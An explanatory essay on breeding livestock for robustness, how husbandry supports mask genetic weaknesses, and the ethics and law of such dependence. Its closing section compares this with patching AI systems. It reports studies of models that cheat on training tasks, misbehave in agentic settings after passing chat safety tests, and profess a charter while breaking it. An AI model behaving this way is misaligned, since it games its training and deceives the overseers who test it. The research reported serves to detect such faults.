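A broader definition covers everything an animal must keep doing in difficult conditions to breed again, such as finding food, fighting infection and maintaining fat reserves. These functions compete for the same resources, so an animal that copes well with heat may cope badly with disease. Their importance also depends on the setting. A wild rabbit must be able to escape predators, but a farmed one has no need to. A thin cow that stops cycling until she regains weight protects her ability to breed later, but a seasonal dairy farm is likely to cull her for it.

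Length of productive life comes closest to a single measure of robustness, because it reflects every challenge the animal has survived. But it is only a fair measure between animals kept in the same conditions, since frail animals also live long on a farm that removes every challenge.

Twenty years after Knap's paper, *Genetic Strategies for Improving Pig Robustness* (2025) still found no universally accepted definition of robustness and no standard way to measure it. This makes breeding companies' claims hard to compare. According to that review, Topigs Norsvin gives robustness more than 25% of the weight in selecting its main sow line, and DanBred reported a figure of about 66% in 2025. DanBred may care more about robustness, or it may count more traits as part of it. One working definition in the review includes efficient growth and weaning many good piglets despite routine disease, which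 covers almost everything a pig breeder would want anyway.

Robustness to disease can also come from either resistance, the ability to limit an infection, or tolerance, the ability to keep performing while infected. In an invented example, pig A carries 2 units of virus and loses 50 g of daily growth per unit, while pig B carries 5 units and loses 20 g per unit. Both lose 100 g a day, so their growth records look the same. But A is more resistant and B more tolerant, and B may infect more of its pen mates.

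Measuring resistance and tolerance directly means infecting pigs on purpose. Uddin (2026), in *Peripheral Blood Mononuclear Cell Transcriptomics in Porcine Reproductive and Respiratory Syndrome*, suggests measuring the immune response to a vaccine instead. A breeding company could do that without bringing the disease into its nucleus herd, but the measurement would be useful only if the vaccine response predicts how pigs cope with a real infection.

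### Controlling disturbances or relying on adaptation

Breeding is only part of what makes a farm robust. *Utilising intrinsic robustness in agricultural production systems*, by ten Napel, Bianchi and Bestman, describes most modern farms as following a "Control Model", in which farmers keep disturbances away from their animals, monitor them constantly and step in when something goes wrong. Under the alternative "Adaptation Model", farmers accept that some disturbances will happen and design the farm so that the animals can cope with them. Like Poppe, ten Napel and colleagues picture a ball that rolls back into its hollow after a push. Under the Control Model the surface is flat, so someone has to block draughts and push the ball back whenever it moves.

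The idea comes partly from engineering, where designers of cars and microchips choose settings that keep a product working despite variation in its parts and surroundings. A pig farmer could choose the stocking density, pen layout and weaning routine that limit the harm from an infection or an aggressive pen mate. Ten Napel and colleagues would still keep out diseases that kill animals before their immune systems can respond, such as virulent avian influenza. They acknowledge that their model trades some output for stability, so farmers would have to cut costs or find buyers willing to pay more.

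Ten Napel and colleagues argue that modern animals need so much protection because farms leave the animals' own defences unused. They see no evidence for the usual explanation, that the genetic potential for a working immune system has declined. They point to studies in which domestic pigs and poultry lived well after release into the wild or large enclosures. However, a later meta-analysis of poultry experiments by van der Most and colleagues found that selection for growth had weakened immune function. The released animals are also weak evidence about today's fastest-growing broilers. Ten Napel and colleagues are more persuasive on husbandry, since the Danish organic herds needed few antibiotics when piglets were weaned later and had more room.

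They also expected no large gains from breeding for general disease resistance. Most pig and poultry breeders now invest in such breeding, which suggests they disagree.

### Two ways to select for robustness

Breeders can select directly on traits such as survival, leg soundness, health and longevity. Dairy breeders have done this for decades. Rauw and Gomez-Raya report that Sweden's national dairy index covered 12 traits as early as 1975, including fertility, stillbirths and temperament. The United States introduced an index in 1994 that combined yield with length of productive life and a measure of udder health, and added fertility and calving ease in 2003.

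Routine antibiotics can distort the survival records used in direct selection, just as timed insemination distorts fertility records. Behaviour can also mislead breeders, because an animal that looks docile may be too frightened to move. Many behavioural traits have heritabilities of 0.1 to 0.4, high enough for selection to work, but Rauw and Gomez-Raya pass on a warning that breeders could produce animals that still suffer but no longer show it.

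The indirect route is to select on reaction norms, choosing sires whose offspring perform well and lose little when conditions worsen. A flat slope is not enough, because an animal that performs badly everywhere also has one. Most genes that raise performance also steepen the slope, but the marker study that Rauw and Gomez-Raya cite found some genes that affect only one of the two, and others that raise performance while flattening the slope. Selecting for both high performance and a flat slope is therefore possible, but slow. It requires records from relatives kept in a wide range of conditions, which is why Knap expected it to need substantial investment in data.

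Animals that are less sensitive to their environment gain less from better feed and housing, so a breeder who serves only farms that can guarantee good conditions has little reason to select for them.

### How prices decide which sire wins

Whichever route breeders take, they must combine robustness with output in a single ranking. They start from a breeding goal, H, which adds up an animal's breeding values (a) after multiplying each by its economic value (v), the extra profit from one more unit of the trait:

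H = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + …

Breeders then rank candidates on a selection index, a weighted sum of what they have recorded. The weights that best predict H are:

b = P⁻¹Gv

P contains the variances and covariances of the recorded traits, and G contains the genetic covariances between those traits and the traits in the goal. A record gets more weight if it is closely tied to genes that increase profit, and less if it is noisy or repeats information in another record. If breeders already have breeding values estimated from all the records together, they can multiply these directly by the economic values.

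Here are two invented sires, with output worth 0.3 per unit:

| | Output | Survival | Total if survival is worth 5 a point | Total if survival is worth 15 a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sire A | +100 | −2 | 30 − 10 = 20 | 30 − 30 = 0 |
| Sire B | +40 | +1 | 12 + 5 = 17 | 12 + 15 = 27 |

Sire A is the better choice as long as a point of survival is worth less than 6. Suppose a point is worth 15 on farms without a certain drug, and the drug costs almost nothing and prevents two-thirds of the losses caused by frailty. With the drug, a point is worth only about 5, so the breeder chooses A, then similar sires in later generations. If the drug is later banned or resistance makes it ineffective, a point is worth 15 again, but the herd still carries the genes that breeders selected when it was worth 5.

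This is another way husbandry masks genetic costs. Timed insemination and routine caesareans hide which animals are fragile, but here the breeder knows that A's offspring survive less well and chooses A anyway, because cheap support has reduced what farmers lose from fragility. The index works as intended, since it reflects farmers' losses, but it omits costs that fall on others, such as antibiotic resistance or the animals' suffering, unless breeders deliberately add a value for them. Rauw and Gomez-Raya cite proposals to do this, including a method for finding suitable weights for traits that matter to society but have no market price.

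A high price for survival doesn't help if nobody records it. Suppose a breeder records only output, which has a heritability of 0.25 and a genetic standard deviation of 50 units. Survival has a genetic standard deviation of 1.5 points and a genetic correlation of −0.4 with output. If v is the value of a point of survival, the weight on the output record is:

b = (0.3 × 2,500 − 30v) / 10,000

The weight is 0.06 when survival is worth 5 and 0.03 when it is worth 15. With only one record, any positive weight ranks the candidates in the same order, so tripling the value of survival doesn't change the ranking. When survival is worth more than 25, the weight turns negative, and the breeder should choose the lowest producers. To find animals that both produce and survive well, the breeder needs records of survival or of a trait genetically linked to it.

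### What resilience is worth to a farmer

Deaths and lost milk have obvious prices, but an animal that often needs checking also costs labour. Berghof and colleagues worked out an economic value for resilience from that labour. In their example, a sensor or a farmer raises an alert when a pig's growth or another daily measure drops so low that only 1% of daily values would normally be lower. Resilient pigs vary less from day to day, so they cross that threshold less often. The value of one unit of variance, measured relative to the population's present variance, is:

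value = 0.5 × z × x × time per alert × hourly wage × days

The threshold x is −2.33 standard deviations, and z, the height of the bell curve at that point, is about 0.026. If each alert takes five minutes, the wage is 15 currency units an hour and fattening lasts 125 days, the value is about −4.8 units per pig, negative because variation costs money. Reducing the variance by a tenth would save about 0.5 units per pig and prevent nearly a third of the alerts.

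That calculation assumes the farmer can hire more help. If working time is fixed at eight hours a day, an hour saved is worth the profit from the extra pigs the farmer could then keep. The two methods give the same answer for 1,500 pigs, but for 2,000 the value of resilience grows in magnitude to about −6.4, more than 60% of the value the researchers assign to growth. That percentage depends on the units chosen for each trait, so it does not mean that resilience is 60% as important as growth.

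Here too, husbandry support lowers the economic value of resilience. If a better sensor halves the time a farmer spends on each alert, the value of the labour that resilience saves also halves. Breeding for resilience may not give each animal more attention, since Berghof and colleagues expect farmers to use the time saved to keep more animals.

Breeders can add the cost of treatments to a breeding goal only if the goal does not already include it. Dairy goals, for example, often include mastitis, while pig and poultry goals have tended to lack health traits.

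Berghof and colleagues then simulated what happens when breeders add an indicator of resilience, such as the variance of daily deviations, to their index. Both populations started with a 1% chance of an alert:

| | Pigs | Dairy cattle |
|---|---|---|
| Traits already in the index | Growth | Milk, longevity, udder health |
| Change in overall genetic gain | +14.6% | +3.0% |
| Change in gain for output | −15.4% | −6.3% |
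| Chance of an alert without the indicator | 1.16% | 0.92% |
| Chance of an alert with the indicator | 0.88% | 0.84% |

Without the indicator, the pigs became less resilient because the simulation assumed an unfavourable genetic correlation between growth and resilience. The cows became more resilient even without it, because selection for longevity and udder health also improved resilience to some extent. This fits the Dutch finding that existing breeding values explain about half of the genetic variation in resilience.

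Nobody knew the true correlation for pigs, so the researchers also tried a favourable one. They acknowledge that both simulations overstate the benefit. One reason is that the pig example treated the indicator as a perfect genetic guide to resilience, which no real indicator is. Four breeding companies helped fund the work.

### What selection has achieved

The most convincing practical results come from dairy cattle, where selection for fertility produced Irish cows that conceive much more readily on pasture. There is less evidence for pigs, and most of it comes from the companies that sell the pigs.

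Topigs Norsvin's *A Robust Strategy for Future Disease Challenges*, a sponsored article, describes a trial in which the company ranked boars from a single stud on their breeding values for coping with disease and bred from the top 30 and bottom 30. When the offspring were about seven weeks old, the company exposed them to a severe strain of the PRRS virus, along with influenza and several bacteria. Mortality differed by up to 10% between the two groups, but the company reports that figure for only one of its genetic lines and doesn't give the number of pigs.

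If the result holds up, breeding values can predict which families survive an outbreak, whereas the feeding patterns of healthy nucleus boars did not. But the comparison is between the extremes of one generation, so it does not show how much hardier the company's pigs have become.

*Genetic Strategies for Improving Pig Robustness* describes a cheaper approach that uses ordinary farm records. Researchers scored 7,256 pigs from two Piétrain sire lines at a boar testing station between 2019 and 2021:

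- R1: the pig survived the fattening period and reached at least 70 kg.
- R2: it also had no visible problems, such as abscesses, diarrhoea or poor condition.
- R3: it also needed no medical treatment.

Pigs with better scores grew faster and ate less, so robustness and efficiency were compatible in these lines, as they were in the French pigs selected for feed efficiency. The scores had low heritabilities, so progress would be slow. According to the review, R2 is the most practical score because it is more heritable than R3 and needs fewer records. But a pig that recovers completely after antibiotics could still score well on R2. Only R3 distinguishes pigs that stayed healthy without drugs from pigs that needed them, so it would be better for breeders who want to reduce dependence on drugs.

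The review also cites a trial that raised a European and an American type of pig under four levels of infection. One type did better in healthy conditions, while the other, hardier type grew faster in poorer conditions. One would expect this change in ranking if companies had selected the two types for different farms.

In 2012 the Farm Animal Welfare Council, which advised the British government, congratulated breeding companies on adding health and robustness to their goals, but it still found welfare problems linked to high production.

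### Crossbreeding

Crossing breeds can improve fitness in one generation, without waiting for selection. A crossbred animal is more likely to carry two different versions of a gene, so a harmful version from one parent often has less effect. According to Rauw and Gomez-Raya, the geneticist Lerner argued in the 1950s that such animals are also less affected by changes in their environment. If so, crossing should flatten reaction norms as well as raise average performance.

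The benefit depends on the combination of genes, so animals don't pass it on in full. Suppose the survival rate of a first cross between two breeds is 4 points higher than the average of those breeds. If the farmer mates these crossbreds with each other, their offspring keep only about 2 of those points. Farmers therefore need a steady supply of purebred parents or a planned rotation of breeds.

Crossing can also hide a decline in the parent lines. If inbreeding or narrow selection weakens both lines, their crossbred offspring may still look vigorous, and a farmer who sees only the crossbreds will not notice the loss. A breeding company has to check the purebred lines separately to detect it.

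### Pigs edited to resist one virus

For a few diseases, a single gene can protect animals better than decades of selection. Ten Napel and colleagues thought such genes were too rare in nature to base a general strategy on, but gene editing can create new ones. PIC has edited the pig gene CD163 so that the PRRS virus can no longer enter the animal's cells. The University of Edinburgh helped develop the pigs, and its commercial arm, Edinburgh Innovations, says they do not become infected and show no sign of other health effects.

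PRRS is a good target because farmers have no cheap way to control it through husbandry. According to a briefing by the Canadian Food Inspection Agency (CFIA, 2026), there is no effective treatment and vaccines work only partly. Resistance therefore has a high economic value, and it should also reduce the antibiotics farmers give for the bacterial infections that follow PRRS.

The edit makes pigs resistant to PRRS, which is much narrower than making them robust. Topigs Norsvin, a competitor of PIC, argues that breeding for a better response to disease in general also prepares pigs for unknown infections and puts less pressure on any one virus to mutate. But pigs that tolerate a virus can keep spreading it. Breeders can combine the two approaches, but the edit may weaken their incentive to do so. In a herd that can't catch PRRS, general disease resilience saves the farmer less money, so an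 index based on farm profit would give it less weight.

Most farmers can't yet buy the pigs. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the edit in April 2025, according to PIC. Health Canada announced in January 2026 that food from the pigs is as safe and nutritious as existing pork (*Canada approves pigs resistant to porcine reproductive and respiratory syndrome viruses*, 2026). The governments of Colombia, Brazil, Argentina, the Dominican Republic and Uruguay have decided to treat the animals like any other pigs, according to PIC.

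Trade is the main obstacle, because American producers export much of their pork. PIC says in *PRRS-Resistant Pig* that it will not sell the pig in the US until at least Mexico, Canada and Japan have approved it. In 2025, a PIC executive quoted in Pork Business' *FDA Grants PIC Approval for PRRS-Resistant Pig Gene-Editing Technology* hoped to have the remaining approvals within six to 18 months, a period that ended in October 2026. AJ Bell's *Genus lifts dividend, starts GBP60 million share buyback as profit up* reports that in September 2026 the chief executive of Genus, PIC's parent company, announced further approvals without naming the countries. According to Genus' *Annual Report*, approvals in Mexico, Japan and China are still outstanding, and sales are just beginning in certain Latin American countries.

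## Whether permanent compensation is acceptable

Breeders have little financial reason to correct a weakness that cheap, reliable support already compensates for, so some breeds may depend on that support permanently. Suppose a breed of cow can't stay healthy in summer without fans, and farmers run the fans every summer for as long as they keep the breed. The cows have lost an ability their ancestors had, but it is less obvious that any cow is worse off or that her breeders did anything wrong.

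### Reasons to accept it

An animal's welfare depends on the life it lives, including the care it gets. The Farm Animal Welfare Committee's *Opinion on the welfare implications of breeding and breeding technologies* (2012), written for the British government, says that cows giving over 11,000 litres per lactation and hens laying over 300 eggs a year can live as well as less productive animals if farmers meet their needs. Those needs include special diets, disease control and skilled keepers, and the committee warns that not every farm provides them.

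Livestock have also long depended on people. Shepherds have always guarded sheep from predators, fed them in bad seasons and helped them give birth. The philosopher Bernard Rollin regarded this as an ancient contract, under which farmers prospered only if their animals did. Rollin thought antibiotics, vaccines and mechanical ventilation broke the contract, because they let farmers keep animals productive in conditions that make them miserable. The history of domestication therefore supports care only if it keeps animals well, and not just productive.

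A third reason is that productive animals can save resources. According to the Farm Animal Welfare Committee, most analyses find that faster-growing, more efficient animals emit less greenhouse gas per unit of meat, milk or eggs, although the committee wants more studies covering the animal's whole life and the production of its feed. American cows' milk yield has risen faster than their feed intake, so each litre took about 15% less feed in 2014 than in 1970. If the feed comes from similar crops, each litre also needs less land.

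Poor health can use up much of the saving. Here are two invented herds that each produce a million kilograms of milk a year:

| | High-output herd | Hardier herd |
|---|---|---|
| Milk per cow per year | 10,000 kg | 8,000 kg |
| Cows in milk | 100 | 125 |
| Years each cow stays in the herd | 2.5 | 4 |
| Young females in rearing, at two years each | 80 | 63 |
| Total animals | 180 | 188 |

The high-output herd has 20% fewer cows but only 4% fewer animals, because its cows need replacing sooner.

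Cheaper production can also increase the number of animals. In *Staying good while playing God*, Sandøe, Nielsen and colleagues (1999) note that intensive farming made chicken so cheap that broiler production boomed worldwide. They start from classical utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total of pleasure minus suffering and counts people's enjoyment of cheap food as well as animals' welfare. But Danes then spent only about 10% of their income on food, so even a 10% rise in food prices from better breeding would cost them about 1% of their income. The researchers conclude that breeders in rich countries should put the quality of animals' lives first when it conflicts with productivity. The argument is weaker where families spend half their income on food.

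### Harm that the support leaves behind

The most direct objection is that support often relieves only part of the harm. The Farm Animal Welfare Committee describes hens whose bones weaken after a season of heavy laying and then break on the farm or on the way to slaughter. It considers that breeding has gone beyond what is acceptable. Some forms of support also cause harm. Rationing feed leaves the parents of broiler chickens hungry, and the committee says that a caesarean almost inevitably causes considerable pain, however well the vet performs it.

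A defender can reply that farmers could fix these faults by improving the particular supports. A 1994 study found that 22% of commercial broilers had obvious trouble walking by slaughter age, but Sandøe and colleagues cite research in which broilers that ate only a few times a day walked much better. The reply fails when the remedy unavoidably causes harm, as in the broiler breeder paradox.

### Failure, withdrawal and costs to others

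Permanent compensation has to work for as long as the breed exists, but a law, a resistant bacterium or a shortage of vets could end it. If a form of support has a 2% chance of ending in any given year, the chance that it ends within 20 years is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about one in three.

An animal's offspring may also live on farms that don't provide the support it received. The Farm Animal Welfare Committee gives the example of a valuable bull, born by planned caesarean and kept on deep straw with an excellent diet. He may appear to have high genetic merit but do badly in standard conditions. If he also sires calves too large for a natural birth, cows will suffer on farms that don't plan caesareans.

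The best reply is that every farm animal depends on some support, and even a hardy cow dies without water. The risk depends on how quickly a failure causes harm and whether anyone can act in time. A backup generator can protect a broiler house if the power fails, and New Zealand dairy farmers had years to prepare for the end of calving induction. The risk is hardest to accept when a support can fail without warning and animals die within hours of losing it.

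Even a support that never fails can harm others. Antibiotics for piglets favour resistant bacteria, which can also infect people, and zinc oxide builds up in soil. The price of these drugs doesn't reflect that harm. A defender of permanent compensation can answer that this is a reason to tax the drugs or find a cleaner support, not to change the breed. That answer holds if a cleaner support exists, but Danish pig farmers only replaced antibiotic growth promoters with zinc oxide.

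### Dependence that grows

A weakness may also worsen while husbandry hides it. Each breeder chooses a slightly more productive sire, and nobody decides how dependent on support the breed should eventually become. Broiler parents, for example, have needed ever tighter rations.

This objection applies more to unchecked selection than to support. Breeders can select for health while farmers continue to provide care, as the genetic improvement in the resilience of Dutch Holsteins since 2005 suggests. Compensating for a weakness is easier to defend if the weakness isn't growing. To tell whether a weakness is growing, breeders need records of how animals perform without full support.

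### An animal that would not otherwise exist

Some people object that breeding an animal unable to live without intervention wrongs the animal itself, even if it gets good care. It is hard to say how. Sandøe and colleagues describe a cow with a genetic tendency to birth problems. If past breeders had selected for easier calving, they would have mated different animals, and she would probably never have existed. So if her life is worth living, the breeders have not made her worse off than she would otherwise have been. This is the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit explored in 1984 for decisions that affect which people will be born.

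Palmer (2012), in *Does breeding a bulldog harm it?*, considers five ways to explain what might still be wrong, and finds a difficulty with each:

| Possible explanation | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| The breeding harms someone else, such as an owner with large vet's bills | It usually benefits the people involved |
| It harms "whichever animal is born", treated as a single individual | Breeders want the trait that causes the problem, so any animal they bred for the purpose would have it |
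| It harms the animal by comparison with a healthy member of its species | What is normal for a species is unclear, and the standard would fall if most of its members were unhealthy |
| It makes the world worse, because a healthier animal could have existed instead | The same reasoning can favour huge numbers of animals with lives barely worth living |
| It shows a bad attitude, such as arrogance | If it harms nobody, it is unclear why the attitude is bad |

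Palmer finds the fourth explanation the most promising. It also accounts for a case that the ordinary idea of harm cannot. One scientist breeds mice that will develop cancer, and another gives healthy mice a drug that causes the same cancer at the same age. Most people see no moral difference between the two, although only the second scientist has made any particular mouse worse off.

The fourth explanation works less well when there is no healthier animal to replace the unhealthy one. Palmer imagines dogs that die at about two, bred for families who would not take on a longer commitment. If their lives are good and the alternative is no dog at all, adding up welfare gives no reason to object. Chicken farming could present a similar problem. Suppose a fast-growing bird's life is worth 2 units of welfare and a slower-growing bird's is worth 5. Replacing 100 fast-growing birds with 80 slower-growing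 ones raises the total from 200 to 400. But if higher prices cut sales to 30 birds, the total falls to 150. Anyone who still prefers the 30 healthier birds must think something other than total welfare matters. If the fast-growing birds' lives are not worth living, however, replacing them is an improvement whatever happens to sales.

Palmer concludes that philosophers need a better account of why breeding unhealthy animals is wrong, not that it is acceptable. The puzzle applies only to creating animals. Once a fragile cow exists, switching off her fans makes her worse off than she would otherwise be. People who breed or buy such animals therefore take on a duty to keep providing the support.

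### Changing an animal's nature

Rollin's ethics start from an animal's telos, the needs and drives that make up its nature, which he called "the pigness of the pig". He thought people should respect the interests that follow from that nature, but he saw nothing wrong with changing the nature itself, within a limit. *Prioritizing the protection of welfare in gene-edited livestock* (Shriver, 2020) quotes his principle that genetically engineered animals should be "no worse off, in terms of suffering" than the parent stock was before the change. The principle compares one generation with another, so it doesn't require showing that any individual is worse off than it would otherwise have been.

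Rollin wrote the principle for genetic engineering, but it can also apply to ordinary selection. It would allow breeding cows that need timed insemination, as long as they suffer no more than their ancestors did. It would rule out breeding broiler parents that are hungrier than their ancestors. The comparison needs a fixed starting point, such as a strain unselected since 1957. If breeders compare each generation only with the one before, they may miss a decline that is too small to notice in any single generation.

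The principle could also permit changes that many people find repellent. Hens in large flocks sometimes peck each other to death, and in 1985 Ali and Cheng reported that hens blind from a natural mutation did not do this and laid more eggs. The philosopher Paul Thompson argued that the leading theories of animal ethics would allow farmers to breed such hens, although most people think it would be wrong. He found no convincing argument for that intuition and tentatively suggested that the fault might lie in the character of people who would breed them. Breeding blind hens would fit the animal to poor surroundings, whereas permanent support fits the surroundings to a weak animal, but in both cases people accept that the animal lacks an ability its ancestors had.

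In *The Blind Hens' Challenge*, Sandøe, Hocking and colleagues (2014) dispute that blind hens are better off. In one later experiment, nearly 30% of chicks from a blind strain died, compared with 4% of sighted chicks. Blind birds also bumped into objects and each other, and spent less time together as a flock. Kramer and Meijboom (2021) argue more generally that nobody may know whether a breeding technology improves welfare until researchers have developed and tested it, and agreed on what welfare means.

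Sandøe and colleagues argue that someone who cares only about welfare could oppose blind hens even if the hens fared slightly better, because they might discourage the search for a better solution. That person would have to show that a better solution is likely and that blind hens would hinder it. The same argument applies to supports, and Göransson's complaint about Swedish pig producers' reliance on antibiotics is some evidence for it.

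*Beyond Welfare* (Gavrell Ortiz, 2004) argues that respect for an animal's dignity counts against engineering it to lack functions normal for its species, even if its welfare improves, though other considerations can outweigh this. Of the arguments here, this one applies most directly to a weakness that a support covers perfectly. But it depends on what is normal for a species, which Palmer considers hard to define. The case against permanent compensation is therefore much stronger for the imperfect supports that farmers use than for a perfect one.

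### The breeding clauses in law

EU Directive 98/58/EC, a 1998 law on the protection of farm animals, forbids breeding that causes or is likely to cause suffering or injury. National rules may allow exceptions for procedures that cause minimal or momentary suffering, or that may require interventions that cause no lasting injury. The directive also forbids keeping an animal for farming unless one can reasonably expect, from its genes or observable traits, that it can live without harm to its health or welfare.

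Taken literally, the second clause could rule out many modern breeds, but authorities have rarely managed to do this. Olsson, Gamborg and Sandøe judged European attempts to deal with breeding problems through welfare law "largely unsuccessful" in *Taking Ethics into Account in Farm Animal Breeding* (2006). Fast-growing breeds make up about 98% of the British market for meat chickens, according to Landmark Chambers' *High Court hands down judgment in controversial chicken farming case* (2023).

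The campaign group The Humane League UK challenged the government under England's version of the second clause for permitting those breeds. According to Farmers Weekly's *Appeals judge throws out case against modern broiler rearing*, the government replied that there was no scientific proof that fast-growing birds suffer health problems as a matter of course. The Court of Appeal dismissed the challenge in *Humane League UK v Secretary of State* (2024) without deciding whether keeping the birds is lawful. The judges could not settle the disputed science, and the campaigners had by then asked them only to interpret the clause.

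That interpretation is stricter than the result suggests. Farmers can't justify harm by pointing to higher productivity. The harm need not be obvious, although minor or brief effects don't count. Identifying harm caused by breeding means comparing the animals with others of the same species bred differently. Like Rollin's principle, this comparison avoids the non-identity problem.

But the Court of Appeal also held that the clause covers only harm that better conditions can't mitigate. If fans keep a cow healthy, the clause doesn't forbid keeping her, however ill she would be without them. If no feeding method prevents both illness and hunger in broiler parents, though, the harm remains in any conditions, and the clause might apply. The judges did not rule on that question, and their decision does not bind courts in the EU. The Humane League UK still believes that the clause clearly prohibits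 fast-growing breeds.

Lawmakers have had more success banning supports, such as growth promoters and medicinal zinc oxide, than banning breeds. Banning a support can reduce pollution or antibiotic resistance, but it helps the animals only if farmers or breeders also deal with the weakness the support compensated for.

### Government advice and the breeders' code

In 2012, the Farm Animal Welfare Committee went further than the law. It called planned caesareans unacceptable and wanted all farm animals to give birth naturally with minimal help. It also wanted vets to refuse any breeding procedure, such as embryo transfer, if they knew the pregnancy would end in a caesarean. More generally, it favoured giving animals the benefit of scientific or moral doubt, and using breeding technology without compromising the essence of each species.

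Even so, the committee was wary of new legislation. Breeding companies work internationally, so strict British rules might move the problem abroad and leave Britain with no influence over it. The committee saw more promise in a voluntary code of good practice.

Europe's breeders already had a breeding code, Code-EFABAR. Rauw and Gomez-Raya trace it to a project that began in 2000 and led to its launch in 2006. The code is meant to define good practice and make breeding more transparent to the public. It covers animal health and welfare, efficiency, genetic diversity and environmental impact. Gamborg, Olsson and Sandøe (2005) wrote *Farm animal breeding related ethical concerns* as its ethics report.

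Olsson and colleagues argue that breeding companies are ethically responsible for the welfare problems that selection can introduce. A few companies choose the parents of animals on thousands of farms, so they can change more than any single farmer can. But under a voluntary code, a company that gives up some output to breed hardier animals can still lose customers to one that doesn't.

### Questions for judging a case

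Because so much depends on the particular support, a useful judgment has to start with how complete, reliable, costly and reversible it is. Four supports give quite different answers:

| | Cooling for dairy cows | Rationing for broiler parents | Routine caesareans for cattle | Drugs for weaned piglets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How complete is the relief? | Good in mild heat, poor in extreme heat | Prevents obesity but leaves hunger | Saves lives but causes pain and scarring | Reduces diarrhoea but does not end it |
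| How reliable is it? | Depends on power and water | Reliable while farmers control the feed | Needs a skilled vet every time | Resistance or a ban can end it |
| What does it cost? | Equipment, energy and water | Little, since it saves feed | A vet's fee, and often antibiotics | Little to the farmer, but it adds to resistance or pollution |
| How reversible is the dependence? | Breeding for heat tolerance is possible but slow | Slower-growing breeds need less rationing | Some herds already manage 50 to 70% natural births | Later weaning can help quickly, but the genetic share is unknown |

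These answers can't be combined into a single score. For example, rationing is cheap and reliable, but that does not make up for months of hunger.

Whether permanent compensation is acceptable also depends on who bears the problems it leaves unsolved. When the animals bear them, as broiler parents do with hunger, farmers have no financial reason to want a different breed. Change then has to come from the law, customers or the breeding company's own standards.

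## Patches and scaffolding that hide defects in AI systems

Companies that develop AI systems also have to decide whether to correct a weakness or compensate for it. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict text. Developers then train it on practice tasks, and a person or another program scores its answers. This training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, much as selection on milk records makes high-yielding cows more common. It favours whatever raises the score, even if the developers wanted something else. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, notes that a model can appear to behave correctly in training while tracking an undesirable proxy, such as what its grader rewards.

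A patch is a narrow correction that developers add after finding a fault. They may retrain the model on examples of the fault, give it an extra instruction with every request, or add a filter that blocks certain outputs. Scaffolding is the surrounding software that gives a model tools and memory, checks its work and makes it try again when it fails.

With these supports, the whole system can score well while the model keeps its defect. The defect shows in situations the supports don't cover, or when someone runs the model without them. Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 10% of tasks, both in chat and when using tools. A filter stops 95% of these actions in chat but only 20% in tool use, so the system's failure rate is 0.5% in chat and 8% in tool use. A company that tests only chat will think it has almost solved the problem.

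Instructions and filters leave the model unchanged, just as a barn fan cools an animal without changing its genes. Retraining changes the model, so it is closer to selecting against one recorded symptom, which may or may not remove the underlying weakness.

Some writers on AI safety have compared training with selective breeding, mainly to ask whether careful trainers could keep AI systems friendly. Comparing patches with husbandry supports extends that analogy. It suggests which tests to run, but evidence about cows and pigs can't show what an AI system will do.

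### Trying the model in new environments

The closest parallel to a breed that does well only in good barns comes from a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. Their model had learned to cheat on its training tasks and had begun to misbehave in other ways. They then gave it ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this eliminated misbehaviour in chat tests, but that up to 70% of the earlier misbehaviour remained in agentic tests, where a model uses tools to carry out a multi-step task.

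Dubiński and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own experiments, mostly with older OpenAI models. Training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as computer code with security holes, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The researchers tried three repairs.

The first was to dilute the harmful examples with harmless ones. One model was trained on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes containing poison. It gave no harmful answers when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when the user was on a fishing trip. Another model, trained on data that was 20% insecure code, gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard test questions, but to 22.3% of the same questions when they were formatted like code.

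The second repair, retraining on 10,000 harmless conversations, worked much better. Harmful answers almost disappeared from the standard test, and even with the code-like format the rate was only 0.41%.

The third repair was to tell the model during training that the bad behaviour was acceptable or expected, so that it would not learn to behave badly in general. This also worked well on standard tests, but some harmless-looking instructions brought the misbehaviour back. This effect was usually weaker when the model trained on its own answers or on examples that included written reasoning. Those conditions are closer to how companies train models. In the Anthropic experiment, this kind of repair reduced misbehaviour by 75 to 90%.

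Testers who don't know what was in the training data are unlikely to think of asking about fishing trips. This is an old problem in machine learning. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes models that perform equally well in testing but behave differently in deployment. The training data don't determine which of several possible models the developers will get, and an ordinary test doesn't reveal which one they have.

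In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) deliberately built an example using models that chose ships for an imaginary trading company. They first trained some models on documents about dispatchers who followed a charter of fair rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximised profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. When the researchers tested cases where the two conflicted, the first group followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time.

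The researchers then replaced 164 of the practice examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the charter. Models that had read about the charter followed it only 13% of the time. In conversation, though, their answers showed about as much knowledge of the charter and support for it as before. Broiler families can likewise look alike in a protected nucleus but differ on ordinary farms.

### Running the model without its supports

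A patch is easiest to see when the fault it covers is harmless. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the pattern to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward for that personality gave higher scores to answers with creature words in 76.2% of the data sets the company checked. Nerdy answers made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The pattern had also spread to answers without that personality.

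OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of the creatures. Users who want the goblins can switch the instruction off. The patch was a stopgap while the company corrected the cause for later models, much as a farmer might run fans while breeding for heat tolerance.

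Scaffolding is harder to judge because it does many things at once. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models directly and inside three scaffolds, scoring 60,112 answers. The tests covered social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). One scaffold had the model alternate between reasoning and acting, and another used several AI agents. Each changed average measured safety by only 0.8 percentage points. The third, map-reduce, which split each question among several workers and combined their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points.

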